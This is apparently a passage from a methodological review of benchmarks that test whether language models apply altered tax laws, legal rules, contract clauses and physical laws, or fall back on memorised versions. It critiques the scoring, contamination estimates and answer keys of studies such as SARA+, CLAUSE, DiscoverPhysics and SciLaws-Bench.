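On statutes this small, GPT-3 got 78 percent of the questions right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the largest ones, with three alternatives for every term and three levels of definitions, it got 75 percent. Rewriting the statutes as plain numbered sentences made almost no difference overall. In about 97 percent of its mistakes, GPT-3 applied a section that didn't apply, as it did in the question about Alexis. Two worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 100 percent on the small statutes, but only to 81 percent on the largest.

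GPT-3 is long obsolete, but its scores are a useful warning for anyone reading later tests. It had no memory of rolangs to mislead it, and it erred because it was bad at finding the right subsection. A model that fails on an altered tax law may have the same trouble.

### Altered tax law

In May 2026 Kordjamshidi and colleagues released SARA+, an altered version of SARA. They had GPT-5.2 change numbers and dates in both the English and Prolog versions of the statutes, and checked the new rules by hand. They also raised or lowered the amounts in the cases by up to 30 percent, and then combined the two changes. For 172 questions that need no calculation, such as whether somebody counts as a dependent, they paraphrased the case without changing the rules or amounts. They instructed models in the prompt to follow the supplied statute "even if it differs from your own knowledge".

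A SARA case that Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, use as an example shows how a changed bracket affects the answer. Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob had no income, and they file separately. Deductions and exemptions of $7,000 leave her with taxable income of $32,212. Her bracket sets the tax at $2,767.50 plus 28 percent of taxable income over $18,450:

2,767.50 + 0.28 × (32,212 − 18,450) = $6,620.86

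Suppose a tester moves the edge of the bracket from $18,450 to $22,000. The fixed amount has to move too, because it is 15 percent of everything below the edge. It becomes $3,300, and the tax is

3,300 + 0.28 × (32,212 − 22,000) = $6,159.36

If the tester forgot the fixed amount, someone with taxable income of $22,001 would owe $532 less than someone with $22,000. Raising Alice's income to $45,000, which is within the 30 percent limit, gives two more answers.

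| Alice's income | Tax under the original bracket | Tax under the new bracket |
|---|---|---|
| $39,212 | $6,620.86 | $6,159.36 |
| $45,000 | $8,241.50 | $7,780.00 |

A model relying on the remembered bracket would get only the middle column right.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues gave the questions to twelve models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows results for seven of them and the average for all twelve. Answers about tax owed had to match the answer key to the dollar. The yes-or-no results cover the 100 questions that involve amounts.

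| Model | Tax owed: original (%) | New figures | New rules | Both | Yes or no: original (%) | New figures | New rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 65 | 68 | 62 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 74 | 75 | 73 | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 95 | 86 | 84 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49 | 51 | 30 | 34 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
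| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 38 | 49 | 32 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| Average of all twelve | 58.3 | 52.9 | 56.1 | 49.6 | 93.2 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 78.1 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues treat a drop in scores under the new rules as a sign of memorisation. But if models were using remembered tax rates, new rules should lower their scores more than new figures, because the remembered rates still apply to a different income. On the questions about tax owed, new figures lowered scores by 5.4 points on average and new rules by only 2.2, and three models did better under the new rules. With about a hundred questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

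Claude Opus 4 is the exception. It lost 19 points when the rules changed and gained 2 when the figures changed, as one would expect from a model that falls back on the real tax code. It did badly again when both changed. To confirm that explanation, someone would have to count how many of its wrong answers match the tax under the original statute.

The yes-or-no scores fell much further, but the drop is hard to explain by recall. Nine models scored between 95 and 99 percent on the originals, and all nine scored between 83 and 86 percent with new figures and between 83 and 85 percent with new rules. If they were failing independently, their scores would be more spread out, so they probably missed many of the same questions. With both changes, several of the models that are best at calculating tax fell below GPT-4o, which hardly ever calculates it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 24 points on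 the yes-or-no questions but only 2 on tax owed, although a remembered rate should have caused errors on both. Some of the questions may be faulty, perhaps because a number differs between the English statute and the Prolog version. Reading the dozen or so questions that every model missed would show whether they are.

Different false statements would also have made recall easier to detect. Where the case figures changed, Kordjamshidi and colleagues wrote the false statements by changing the correct tax by about 1 to 5 percent. In the example with both changes, the true statement is that Alice owes $7,780, and a false one might say she owes $8,000. A model that applies the original bracket gets $8,241.50 and rejects both statements, so it still scores 50 percent. If the false statement used $8,241.50 instead, the same model would accept it, reject the true statement and score zero.

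Paraphrasing made no real difference. On the questions with no calculation, the average went from 88.8 to 88.2 percent.

### Does a logic solver help?

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also paired each model with a logic solver. The model translated the facts of a case into Prolog, and the solver applied the statute to produce the answer. They concluded that such systems are more robust, and the averages below appear to support this strongly.

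| Questions | What changed | Model alone (%) | Model with solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | Nothing | 58.3 | 82.9 |
| Tax owed | Figures | 52.9 | 79.2 |
| Tax owed | Rules | 56.1 | 79.5 |
| Tax owed | Both | 49.6 | 79.8 |
| Yes or no, with amounts | Nothing | 93.2 | 94.1 |
| Yes or no, with amounts | Figures | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| Yes or no, with amounts | Rules | 83.4 | 93.5 |
| Yes or no, with amounts | Both | 78.1 | 92.2 |
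| Yes or no, no calculation | Nothing | 88.8 | 78.6 |
| Yes or no, no calculation | Wording | 88.2 | 78.8 |

The comparison favors the solver, though. The solver started with SARA's hand-written Prolog rules, with the altered numbers already filled in, so the model never had to read the new law. Recalling the old tax bracket would not have affected the result, because nothing the model wrote contained a tax rate. The same Prolog rules also produced the answer key. If the English statute disagreed with them anywhere, a model working alone would be marked wrong, while the solver would not.

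These runs also show how much scores can move for other reasons. When only the rules changed, the models had the same facts to translate as before, yet o4-mini's score on tax owed fell from 85 to 69 percent and o1's from 79 to 66, while GPT-5's rose from 83 to 89. Some translation mistakes may matter only under the new rules, but swings this large are a reason to treat Claude Opus 4's 19-point difference with more caution.

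The solver clearly fixes arithmetic errors. GPT-4o scored 10 percent on tax owed without a solver and 82 percent with one, so it must have been extracting the facts well and then miscalculating. On questions with no calculation, the solver lowered scores by about 10 points.

A fairer test would make the model translate the statute as well. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) did this with several kinds of rules, including SARA's. Some of SARA's Prolog programs contain the errors described earlier. On 35 especially hard tax questions, four of eight models did better writing the whole program than answering directly, and the other four did worse.

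| Model | Direct answer (%) | Own Prolog program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 |
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 0.9 |

The margins of error are around 15 points, but differences this large in both directions rule out a steady advantage for the solver. Writing a program has another benefit, because a broken program gives no answer instead of a wrong one. In earlier results that Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 answered 76 percent of SARA's tax questions correctly on its own and 24 percent wrongly. With Prolog it wrote itself, it got 53 percent right and 13 percent wrong and gave no answer to the rest, a trade-off that a tax office might well prefer.

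### The contamination quiz

Kordjamshidi and colleagues estimated contamination with a five-option quiz. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote four paraphrases of each case by swapping ordinary words, such as "equivalent" for "equal". Many models favour certain letters, so the first round offered only the four paraphrases and "none of these" to find which positions a model tends to avoid. In the second round, the original text replaced a paraphrase in one of those positions.

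The contamination estimate is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often the model picks the original and *p*ₑ is how often it picked that position when the original wasn't there. If a model picks the original 70 percent of the time from a position it otherwise picks 10 percent of the time, the estimate is 0.60/0.90, or 67 percent.

Models with high estimates also tended to do well on the yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3 Pro had an estimate above 90 percent and scored 94.9 percent on the full set, while GPT-4.1 had an estimate of about 31 percent and scored 85.7 percent. But newer models are more capable and also more likely to have had SARA in their training data, so this is weak evidence that contamination raised the scores. GPT-5.1 scored highest on tax owed, although its estimate was only 47 percent.

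Even a model that had never seen SARA might pick the original in the quiz, because it reads more naturally than a version with swapped words. The researchers told Claude to avoid odd substitutions, but a better safeguard would be to run the quiz on new cases in the same style, written after the models' training ended. Any "contamination" measured on those cases would show how much style gives the original away.

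A model can also recognise a case without knowing its answer. For a study with another purpose, Sadowski and Chudziak removed a needed number, usually somebody's income, from 78 SARA cases. A model that had memorised the answers could still have given the right tax. None of the six models did so more than 1.3 percent of the time, even counting answers within 10 percent of the original. One of them was GPT-5.2, which recognises about two thirds of the cases, judging by the quiz. The prompt let models decline to answer, which may have hidden some memorised answers, but many responses were not refusals and almost none of those matched the original tax.

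### Missing and contradictory facts

In Sadowski and Chudziak's study, the right response to a defective case was to return no answer. Besides the cases with missing numbers, they made 108 with contradictory facts. In one, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately in 2017.

When a number was missing, models declined to answer 27 to 92 percent of the time. When facts conflicted, the four models that were accurate on normal cases declined at most 15 percent of the time and gave the original case's answer 63 to 76 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini calculated $6,621 for Alice, as if the sentence about filing jointly weren't there.

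The old answer still follows from one of the two conflicting statements, so the model may have reached it by using that statement rather than by recall. If it had used the joint return, all of the couple's taxable income would fall in the 15 percent bracket and the tax would be under $5,600. A reversed test, with a couple who originally filed jointly and an inserted sentence about filing separately, would show whether models tend to use the original fact or separate returns.

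When Sadowski and Chudziak used a separate prompt to ask whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, without asking for the tax, the four accurate models identified 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. They flagged nearly all conflicts about filing status, but only 30 to 59 percent of those in which somebody has a child and also has no dependents. Those two statements can both be true, because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions, so it was sometimes correct not to flag them.

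Discarding the answer whenever this check found a contradiction raised the share of conflicting cases left unanswered to between 70 and 83 percent across the six models. Accuracy on normal cases fell by at most 5.1 points. Asking the ordinary question three times and looking for disagreement among the answers worked much less well.

A tester could use the same check on altered statutes to catch leftover parts of the old rule that contradict the new one. The tester should act only on reported contradictions and ignore reports of missing facts. The models reported missing facts 80 percent of the time on normal SARA cases, because a strict reader can always ask for another detail about a taxpayer.

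The study also shows how much the answer format affects scores. GPT-5.2 came within 10 percent of the correct answer in only 29.7 percent of the normal cases, although it got 73 percent of the SARA+ tests right to the dollar. Sadowski and Chudziak let it return only a single number and used its default setting, which limited how much it could work through the calculation.

### Majority and minority rules

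American states often answer the same legal question differently, so a tester can find variants of a rule in real law. Doyle and Tucker's *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, compares three kinds of rule: one that most states follow, one that few follow, and a hypothetical one that no state has adopted. It covers damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, which restrict where people may work after leaving a job. For each area, Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts, designed so that changing the rule changes the outcome. The prompt stated the rule and asked the model to answer as a legal expert taking an exam.

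Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones. If models simply did better with rules they had seen more often, they should have done worst on the hypothetical rules, which are in no state's law. Some other factor must make real but uncommon rules harder than invented ones.

Doyle and Tucker suggest that the more common rule interferes. Textbooks and court opinions usually discuss a minority rule alongside the majority rule, often to say that most states reject the minority rule. Including a minority rule in a prompt may therefore lead a model to recall the majority rule as well. A hypothetical rule also contradicts the majority rule, but it may be less likely to have this effect because those sources don't discuss the two together.

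A question about damages could directly test whether a model reasons or recalls. Suppose a driver loses $100,000 in an accident and was 20 percent at fault. Most states reduce the award by the driver's share of the fault, while a few award nothing to anyone who was even partly at fault. An invented rule might subtract twice the driver's share.

| Rule in the prompt | Correct award |
|---|---|
| Majority: subtract the share of fault | $80,000 |
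| Minority: any fault bars recovery | $0 |
| Hypothetical: subtract twice the share of fault | $60,000 |

If a model answers $80,000 under the minority rule, the majority rule has probably interfered. An answer of $100,000 would need another explanation. This minority rule is the easiest of the three to apply, so difficulty could hardly explain a low score on it. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a court will enforce a noncompete agreement, is much less informative because there is only one way to be wrong.

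The study is too small to support the whole argument. Three areas with up to 12 sets of facts each give at most 36 questions for each kind of rule. At a score of 80 percent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/36), or 6.7 points, so if the scores were independent, two kinds of rule could differ by 18 points by chance. Using the same facts with every rule should narrow that margin, but adding more models wouldn't help much. The small number of rules is a bigger problem. If each area supplies one minority rule, the result for minority rules depends on only three, and one badly worded rule could change how the kinds of rule rank. Researchers may also write a hypothetical rule more clearly than courts and legislatures write real ones.

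*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a study of how models treat legal sources, points to the opposite danger. It reports that models tend to trust authoritative but false text even when it conflicts with what they know, and that larger models do so more. In an altered-rule test, this tendency would look like careful reading. Both tendencies may be real, since a model can follow an authoritative-sounding citation in one prompt and revert to the usual rule in another.

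### Guessing a hidden clause

Contracts have customary terms, much as states have majority rules. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, measured how strongly models predict these terms. They took real contracts, hid one clause, described a dispute that the clause would decide, and asked models what the parties had agreed. In one contract, between a rapper and a booking agency, the hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. In the dispute, the rapper cancelled after a fall.

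Across three such contracts, members of the public chose the right answer from four options 55 percent of the time, lawyers 59 percent and six leading models 88 percent. The models then scored 87 percent on 119 further contracts, most of them too new for the models to have memorised. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did as well as usual on the 112 filed after their training ended.

The models did much worse when the hidden clause departed from legal or market custom. They were right 93.6 percent of the time when it followed custom and 59.8 percent when it didn't. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a customary term. One of these contracts let a licensee pass its rights to anybody without asking the owner. The percentages are approximate, because a language model classified the clauses as customary or not, and the overall score implies that only about 22 of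 the 119 clauses departed from custom.

The relevant clause was missing from the contract, so a wrong guess doesn't show that a model failed to follow the text. It is reasonable to expect the usual term when a contract doesn't specify one. But 59.8 percent is well above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, so the models must have been picking up hints from the surrounding clauses. This is a problem for anyone who alters a single clause in a real contract, since the rest of the document may still hint at the original.

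Arbel and Hoffman also tested the influence of custom by changing or removing the rest of the contract. Accuracy fell from 88 to 60 percent when they rewrote the first three contracts to favour the other side, and was 68 percent when they gave the models only the contract's title. Removing the text didn't reduce accuracy on two of the contracts, but it left the models barely better than chance on the rapper's contract. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that general expectations account for about two thirds of the models' success and the specific wording for the other third.

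Another of their tests is less convincing. They selected disputes that models tended to get wrong without the contract, and found that supplying it raised accuracy from 26 to 49 percent. But these were yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed at random once it had the contract would have improved by almost the same amount.

Some mistakes, like copying the $15 from the credit card clause, came from misreading the contract rather than from remembering custom. Another such mistake occurred in a dispute over unwanted bottles, where the hidden clause set the price at current market rates or the cost of materials and storage. Of the 84 runs that correctly found the buyer liable, none gave the right price, and 81 gave the fixed price printed elsewhere in the contract.

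The 22 or so contracts that depart from custom would make a good test of recall if their unusual clauses were put back. A model that still gave the customary answer with the clause in front of it would be favoring the common rule over the one that applies, as models seem to do with minority rules.

### Contracts altered to contain errors

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAUSE, the largest collection of altered contracts, made from two public sets of real agreements. It has more than 7,500 contracts with about 24,000 changes. A language model introduced vague wording, left out necessary terms, used defined terms inconsistently, broke cross-references and made clauses contradict each other. About half the changes conflict with another part of the contract and half with the law. Another round of prompts filtered out weak changes. Three specialists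 in language technology then reviewed a sample and approved 98.6 percent of it, but a lawyer had checked only the categories of change.

In the simplest task, a model had to decide whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The four models were GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all now outdated. Original and altered contracts were about equally common, so guessing would score about 50 percent. In the larger of the two sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48 percent and GPT-4o mini scored 33 percent on ambiguities that conflict with the law.

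The published precision and recall explain these scores better than accuracy does. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly every contract, including about 92 percent of the altered ones and about 95 percent of the originals. GPT-4o mini flagged 48 percent of the altered contracts and 82 percent of the originals. A model that couldn't tell them apart would flag both equally often, so this gap suggests a problem with the prompt or the labels. The originals may also contain real flaws, since long commercial agreements often have vague terms and broken cross-references, and a model that correctly flags one is marked wrong.

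A model scores well on CLAUSE by objecting to an altered clause, but in a test of recall it should score well by applying the clause as altered. Where the change conflicts with a statute that isn't in the prompt, the model even has to remember the law to notice the problem. To test recall with these contracts, someone would have to add facts to each one and work out what the altered clause requires. That is feasible for a changed deadline or payment, but not for a clause deliberately made vague.

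## Science and medicine: altered physical laws and invented facts

A legislature can change a single tax bracket, but physical laws can't be changed, so altered physics exists only on paper or in a simulation. A tester can state the new law and ask the model what follows from it, as in the tax and contract questions, or hide the law and ask the model to infer it from observations.

Discovering a hidden law and applying a stated one take different skills. A model may fail to discover a law because it chose poor experiments or mistook noise for a pattern, and neither mistake has much to do with memory. When a model misapplies a law stated in the prompt, there are fewer explanations besides reliance on memory. But most published tests of altered physics hide the law, so there is much less evidence about how well models apply a law they are given.

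### Applying a stated law

Planetary orbits make a good test of applying a stated law, because the familiar result depends on the exact form of the force. A planet moving in a circle of radius *r* with period *T* accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². Real gravity supplies an acceleration of *k*/*r*², where *k* is a constant, so

*T*² = 4π²*r*³/*k*

This is Kepler's third law for a circular orbit. If gravity fell off with the cube of distance, it would supply *k*/*r*³ instead, and

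*T*² = 4π²*r*⁴/*k*

The period then grows as the square of the distance instead of the distance to the power of 1.5. Suppose the question sets the new constant so that a planet at Earth's distance still orbits in one year.

| Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Correct period, inverse cube (years) | Recall answer, inverse square (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 9 | 81 | 27 |

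The first row can't distinguish the two laws, but at four times the distance, an answer of 8 years would suggest that the model recalled Kepler's law. To keep the comparison fair, the base item should also ask the model to derive the period from the stated force, since quoting Kepler's law takes less work than deriving the period.

### Inferring a law and then using it

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest published test. The models have to infer each law before they use it, so a wrong prediction can come from a mistake in either step.

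Zhang wrote 10 to 12 everyday observations for each of three worlds. In one world, force is proportional to speed (*F* = *mv*) instead of acceleration (*F* = *ma*), so a block moves at full speed the moment somebody pushes it and stops the moment they let go. Another world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises by nature. In the third, called Decay World, every measured quantity loses 1 percent of its value each second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup and the radius of an orbit.

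A model first proposes rules that explain the observations, then restates them precisely, predicts what happens in new situations, and checks its work for errors. Each stage is a new session that receives only the text from earlier stages. When proposing rules, the model must not use textbook words such as "inertia" or "energy", even to deny that they apply.

Zhang tested three models, with five runs of each in each world. The table shows how many runs passed.

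| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

A single wrong prediction fails the whole run, so the models got a larger share of individual predictions right than these scores suggest. In the first two worlds, a run also fails if its rules are repetitive or badly organised. All three of GPT-5.5's failures in the *F* = *mv* world happened for this reason, and its physics was right in every run there. Judged on physics alone, 9 of the 15 runs in that world passed.

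The individual predictions are better evidence about recall. In the *F* = *mv* world, a stone falls at a steady speed, so it takes twice as long to fall from a tower twice as tall, compared with 1.41 times as long under real physics. None of the 45 numerical predictions in this world combined the right direction with a ratio from real physics. Zhang reports that Gemini brought *F* = *ma* into its rules in four of its five runs, but its predictions still passed in three of those four.

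In Decay World, by contrast, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang attributes these errors to reliance on real physics, most often to the assumption that energy is what decays. For example, a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second and loses 1 percent of its speed each second should spin at about 73 after 100 seconds. If it lost 1 percent of its energy each second instead, it would still spin at about 121, because a spinning object's energy depends on the square of its speed. One of the observations describes a top slowing from 100 to 60.5 in 50 seconds, which rules out the energy assumption.

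The models usually missed their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 runs contained an error in the first three stages, and the model reported no error in 22 of them when it reviewed its work.

Two language models judged every answer, and a human audit settled their disagreements. In the first audited round for the *F* = *mv* world, the audit upheld the Claude judge's grade in 10 of 12 disputes, but in the first for Aristotle's world, it upheld the GPT judge's grade in 14 of 17. Choosing a single judge based on its results in one of these worlds would therefore have meant using the less accurate judge in the other. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes reported forbidden words that were not in the response, an error that a simple text search would catch.

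### When one change upsets the rest

Some of the 23 wrong predictions may be reasonable responses to questions that have no consistent answer. One Decay World question involves a marble circling a heavy sphere at a distance of 1 metre. The answer key applies the 1 percent rule to the radius, which gives 0.55 metres after a minute. But the marble's speed should also fall by 1 percent each second, which contradicts ordinary gravity, under which a marble moves faster in a smaller orbit.

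A model could try to resolve the conflict by applying the 1 percent loss to the marble's speed, as a kind of drag, and leaving gravity alone. Under ordinary mechanics, the radius would then shrink by about 2 percent each second, to 0.30 metres after a minute. The grader would count this as a wrong ratio, even though the model had used the new rule and worked out its consequences. Zhang's total of 23 combines four questions, so it doesn't show how many of the errors came from this one.

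Aristotle's world has a related problem. One question asks what a feather does in a chamber without air, and the answer key treats the situation as impossible because Aristotle rejected the vacuum. None of the 12 observations implies that a vacuum is impossible. A model could learn from them that a pebble falls faster through air than through honey and conclude that the feather would fall quickly. Recognising the physics as Aristotle's and remembering his view of vacuums would help a model give the official answer, so the question partly rewards recall.

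The inverse-cube law also leaves some questions without a usable answer. It allows perfectly circular orbits, but a planet moving slightly too fast would spiral away and one moving slightly too slowly would fall into the Sun. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, so Mars would not stay in orbit under this law, and the question "How long would a year on Mars be?" has no answer. The weight of a person standing on the Earth would be infinite if every part of a solid, continuous Earth pulled with an inverse-cube force.

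Physical laws are harder to alter than contracts because they depend on one another, so changing one can contradict another that the tester meant to keep. A credit card that charges "whichever is lesser" is odd, but its minimum payment is still easy to compute. The safest approach is to ask about a small system, list every law that still applies, and have two people solve each question by different methods before testing any model on it. A simulation also helps because it produces a definite motion, though the tester still has to check that the description in the prompt matches the simulation.

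### Discovering a hidden law

NewtonBench (Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, 2025) hides the law from the model and lets it run experiments. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on a familiar law that the researchers altered while keeping the units consistent. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which gravity falls off with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2.

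Each area has 27 tasks, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). They combine three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three kinds of setting. The law may stand alone or be part of a larger system whose other equations the model is given. That study scores answers by having a language model judge whether the submitted law is equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of physical constants. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the model is also told from the start which variables matter, which removes much of the work of real discovery.

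*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models in the original study got about 30 percent of the complex tasks right, and that slight noise in the measurements halved accuracy. Noise makes any law harder to find, so the drop in accuracy does little to show whether the models relied on memory.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) gives models measurements instead of letting them run experiments. In 111 of its 239 problems, the researchers took a known equation and solved it for a different variable, as *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. For example, Newton's law of gravitation could become a formula for distance. The law hasn't changed, so a model that recalls the original and can do the algebra will still succeed. The other 128 problems combine familiar scientific terms with invented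 ones, so recalling a formula is not enough. The best method in the 2025 study scored 31 percent.

DiscoverPhysics, by Wiemann and colleagues, tests models in 22 simulated worlds, whose features include gravity that fades out over short distances, forces that reverse direction over time, and invisible particles that pull on visible ones. The model is told in the prompt that the laws may differ from our own. It places particles, watches how they move, and then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. It passes if its prediction error is small and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

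Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models, passing 26 percent of the worlds on a single try and 50 percent in at least one of five tries. GPT-5.5 passed 22 and 36 percent. Both struggled with worlds that had hidden features, such as extra dimensions or several kinds of particle. Wiemann and colleagues blame most failures on too little experimentation. One model, for example, missed a force that changed over time because it took measurements at too few moments. Too little experimentation is a failure of research method, and a model with no memory of Newton's laws could fail in the same way.

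### Published formulas with a new term

SciLaws-Bench, by Huang and colleagues (not the MATH-Perturb team), tests recall more directly. It covers 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In its "real" half, models try to improve on published formulas using existing data. In the "parallel" half, the researchers alter a published formula, usually by adding a term, and run a simulation with it. A model chooses which measurements to take and then proposes a formula to explain them.

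The score depends on how much of the hidden formula the model finds. The published formula alone scores 0.5, finding most of the added terms raises this to 0.75, and the complete hidden law scores 1. A model that only recalls the published formula therefore scores 0.5, but a model can also reach that score by analysing the data.

Before the test, Huang and colleagues checked which published formulas the models already knew. They described the variables, supplied no data, and asked each model five times for the standard formula. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of the five answers matched it. All fourteen models recalled the formulas for 11 problems, and no model recalled the formulas for 46 others. The table compares the models' average results on these two groups of problems.

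| Outcome | Formula known to all 14 models (%) | Formula known to none (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least the published formula | 92 | 61 |
| The complete hidden law | 12–13 | 12–13 |

Knowing the published formula helped models find that formula but not the new part. It may even have made the new part slightly harder to find. Among attempts that got at least as far as the published formula, about one in seven found the whole law when the formula was famous, compared with about one in five when no model knew it. This could be a milder form of the interference that Doyle and Tucker suspected with minority rules in law, but 11 famous problems are too few to be sure. Results also varied widely between models, with GPT-6 finding the complete law in 42 percent of all the problems and GPT-4o mini in none.

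The clearest example is the Beer–Lambert law, which chemists use to measure the concentration of a substance in a solution. Under this law, the solution's absorbance, a measure of how much light it absorbs, is proportional to the concentration and to the distance the light travels through it. All fourteen models recovered this law, but none found the complete altered version.

The models may have recognised the familiar law and stopped looking, or noise may have hidden the change. Random noise can make up as much as a tenth of the variation in a simulated measurement, which might hide a small extra term from any investigator. The tester could check this by fitting both the published law and the true one to the measurements each model took. If the true law fits clearly better, the model missed something it could have found, but if it fits no better, those measurements couldn't have revealed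 it.

A language model assigned the structure scores. When five experts checked a sample of 135, the model's score matched theirs exactly only two thirds of the time, though it was almost never more than one level off. Since 0.75 and 1 are neighbouring levels, the rates for complete laws are less certain than they appear.

A complete recovery can also come from memory. GPT-5.5 found the whole hidden law for how strongly crystals bend light of different wavelengths:

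*n*² = *A* + *B*/(*λ*² − *C*) + *Dλ*²

Here *n* is the refractive index, *λ* is the wavelength, and the other letters are constants for each crystal. The last term was added, but researchers have long used formulas of this form for real crystals, such as beta barium borate. GPT-5.5 took measurements and compared several formulas before choosing this one, so it used the data, but it may well have remembered the formula it chose. The same problem arises when an altered credit card clause matches another bank's real one.

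### Why a good fit is not enough

A formula can fit every measurement and still be the wrong law, because many different curves pass close to the same points. One SciLaws problem concerns how electric charge is distributed inside a proton. GPT-5.4 mini tried six kinds of formula on data covering values of one variable, *Q*², up to 1.83, and all six fitted about equally well. But at *Q*² = 5.85, near the top of the range used for scoring, their predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02.

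Another problem asks for the law behind the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958. In the parallel version, the hidden law was an exponential curve. GPT-5.5 tried an exponential but then submitted a quadratic:

*c* = 369.4 + 1.880*x* + 0.01375*x*²

where *c* is the concentration in parts per million and *x* is the number of years since 2000. It earned 0.25, the score for finding only the trend. An exponential curve can stay within 1.3 parts per million of this quadratic from 1958 to 2026, which is less than the normal seasonal swing. By 2100 that exponential reaches about 843 parts per million, and the quadratic reaches only 695. On the real data, the same model submitted a different formula that predicted held-out measurements better than the best published one did.

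Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem across the "real" half of the test. The formula that fitted better was also the more scientifically valid one in 53.6 percent of pairs (counting ties as half), barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, but its explanations scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference well within the margin of error. More tellingly, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with extra rounds of experiments, while its explanations didn't improve significantly after the fourth round.

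A tester therefore has to compare the submitted law with the hidden one directly, or make predictions far outside the range of the data. Measurements are most useful for testing recall where the altered law and the original disagree most.

### When nobody mentions a change

In all these tests, the researchers tell the model that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* In their LongChang test, they put a model in a simulated room of balls and boxes and tell it to "explore freely and report what you learn". It can push, throw and hold objects or build its own instruments. Fourteen scenes each have one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. A fifteenth has ordinary physics.

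To count as a discovery, a report had to identify the altered law fully and support every claim with recorded experiments. GPT-6 Astra did this in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7 percent). None of the other 11 models did.

GPT-6 Astra identified the law in 8 of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 7, but the judge found unsupported claims in all of Claude's reports. Claude explored for about twice as long, so its reports may have contained more claims for the judge to reject. The judge was also an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two OpenAI models got the highest marks for evidence. They may deserve those marks, but a judge from another company would make the comparison more convincing.

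Models sometimes saw the effect of an altered law and ignored it. In one scene, a constant force pushes a red ball north, and any push or throw temporarily switches the force off. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving on its own, postponed its planned collision test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash treated a similar restart as unimportant and carried on with its planned tests, though nothing shows that it was recalling ordinary physics.

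Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered, asked it to find any changes and gave it a clue for each scene. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7 percent (7 runs) to 28.6 percent (12 runs), though with so few runs the increase could be due to chance. The ability to build instruments seemed to matter about as much, since the rate without it was 4.8 percent.

The scene with ordinary physics is an unusually good control. A test with only altered scenes would reward a model that reports a strange law everywhere. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on the ordinary scene, either for claiming an altered law that wasn't there or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, inferred that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. Tests that use altered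 contracts and statutes also need some unchanged documents as controls.

### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

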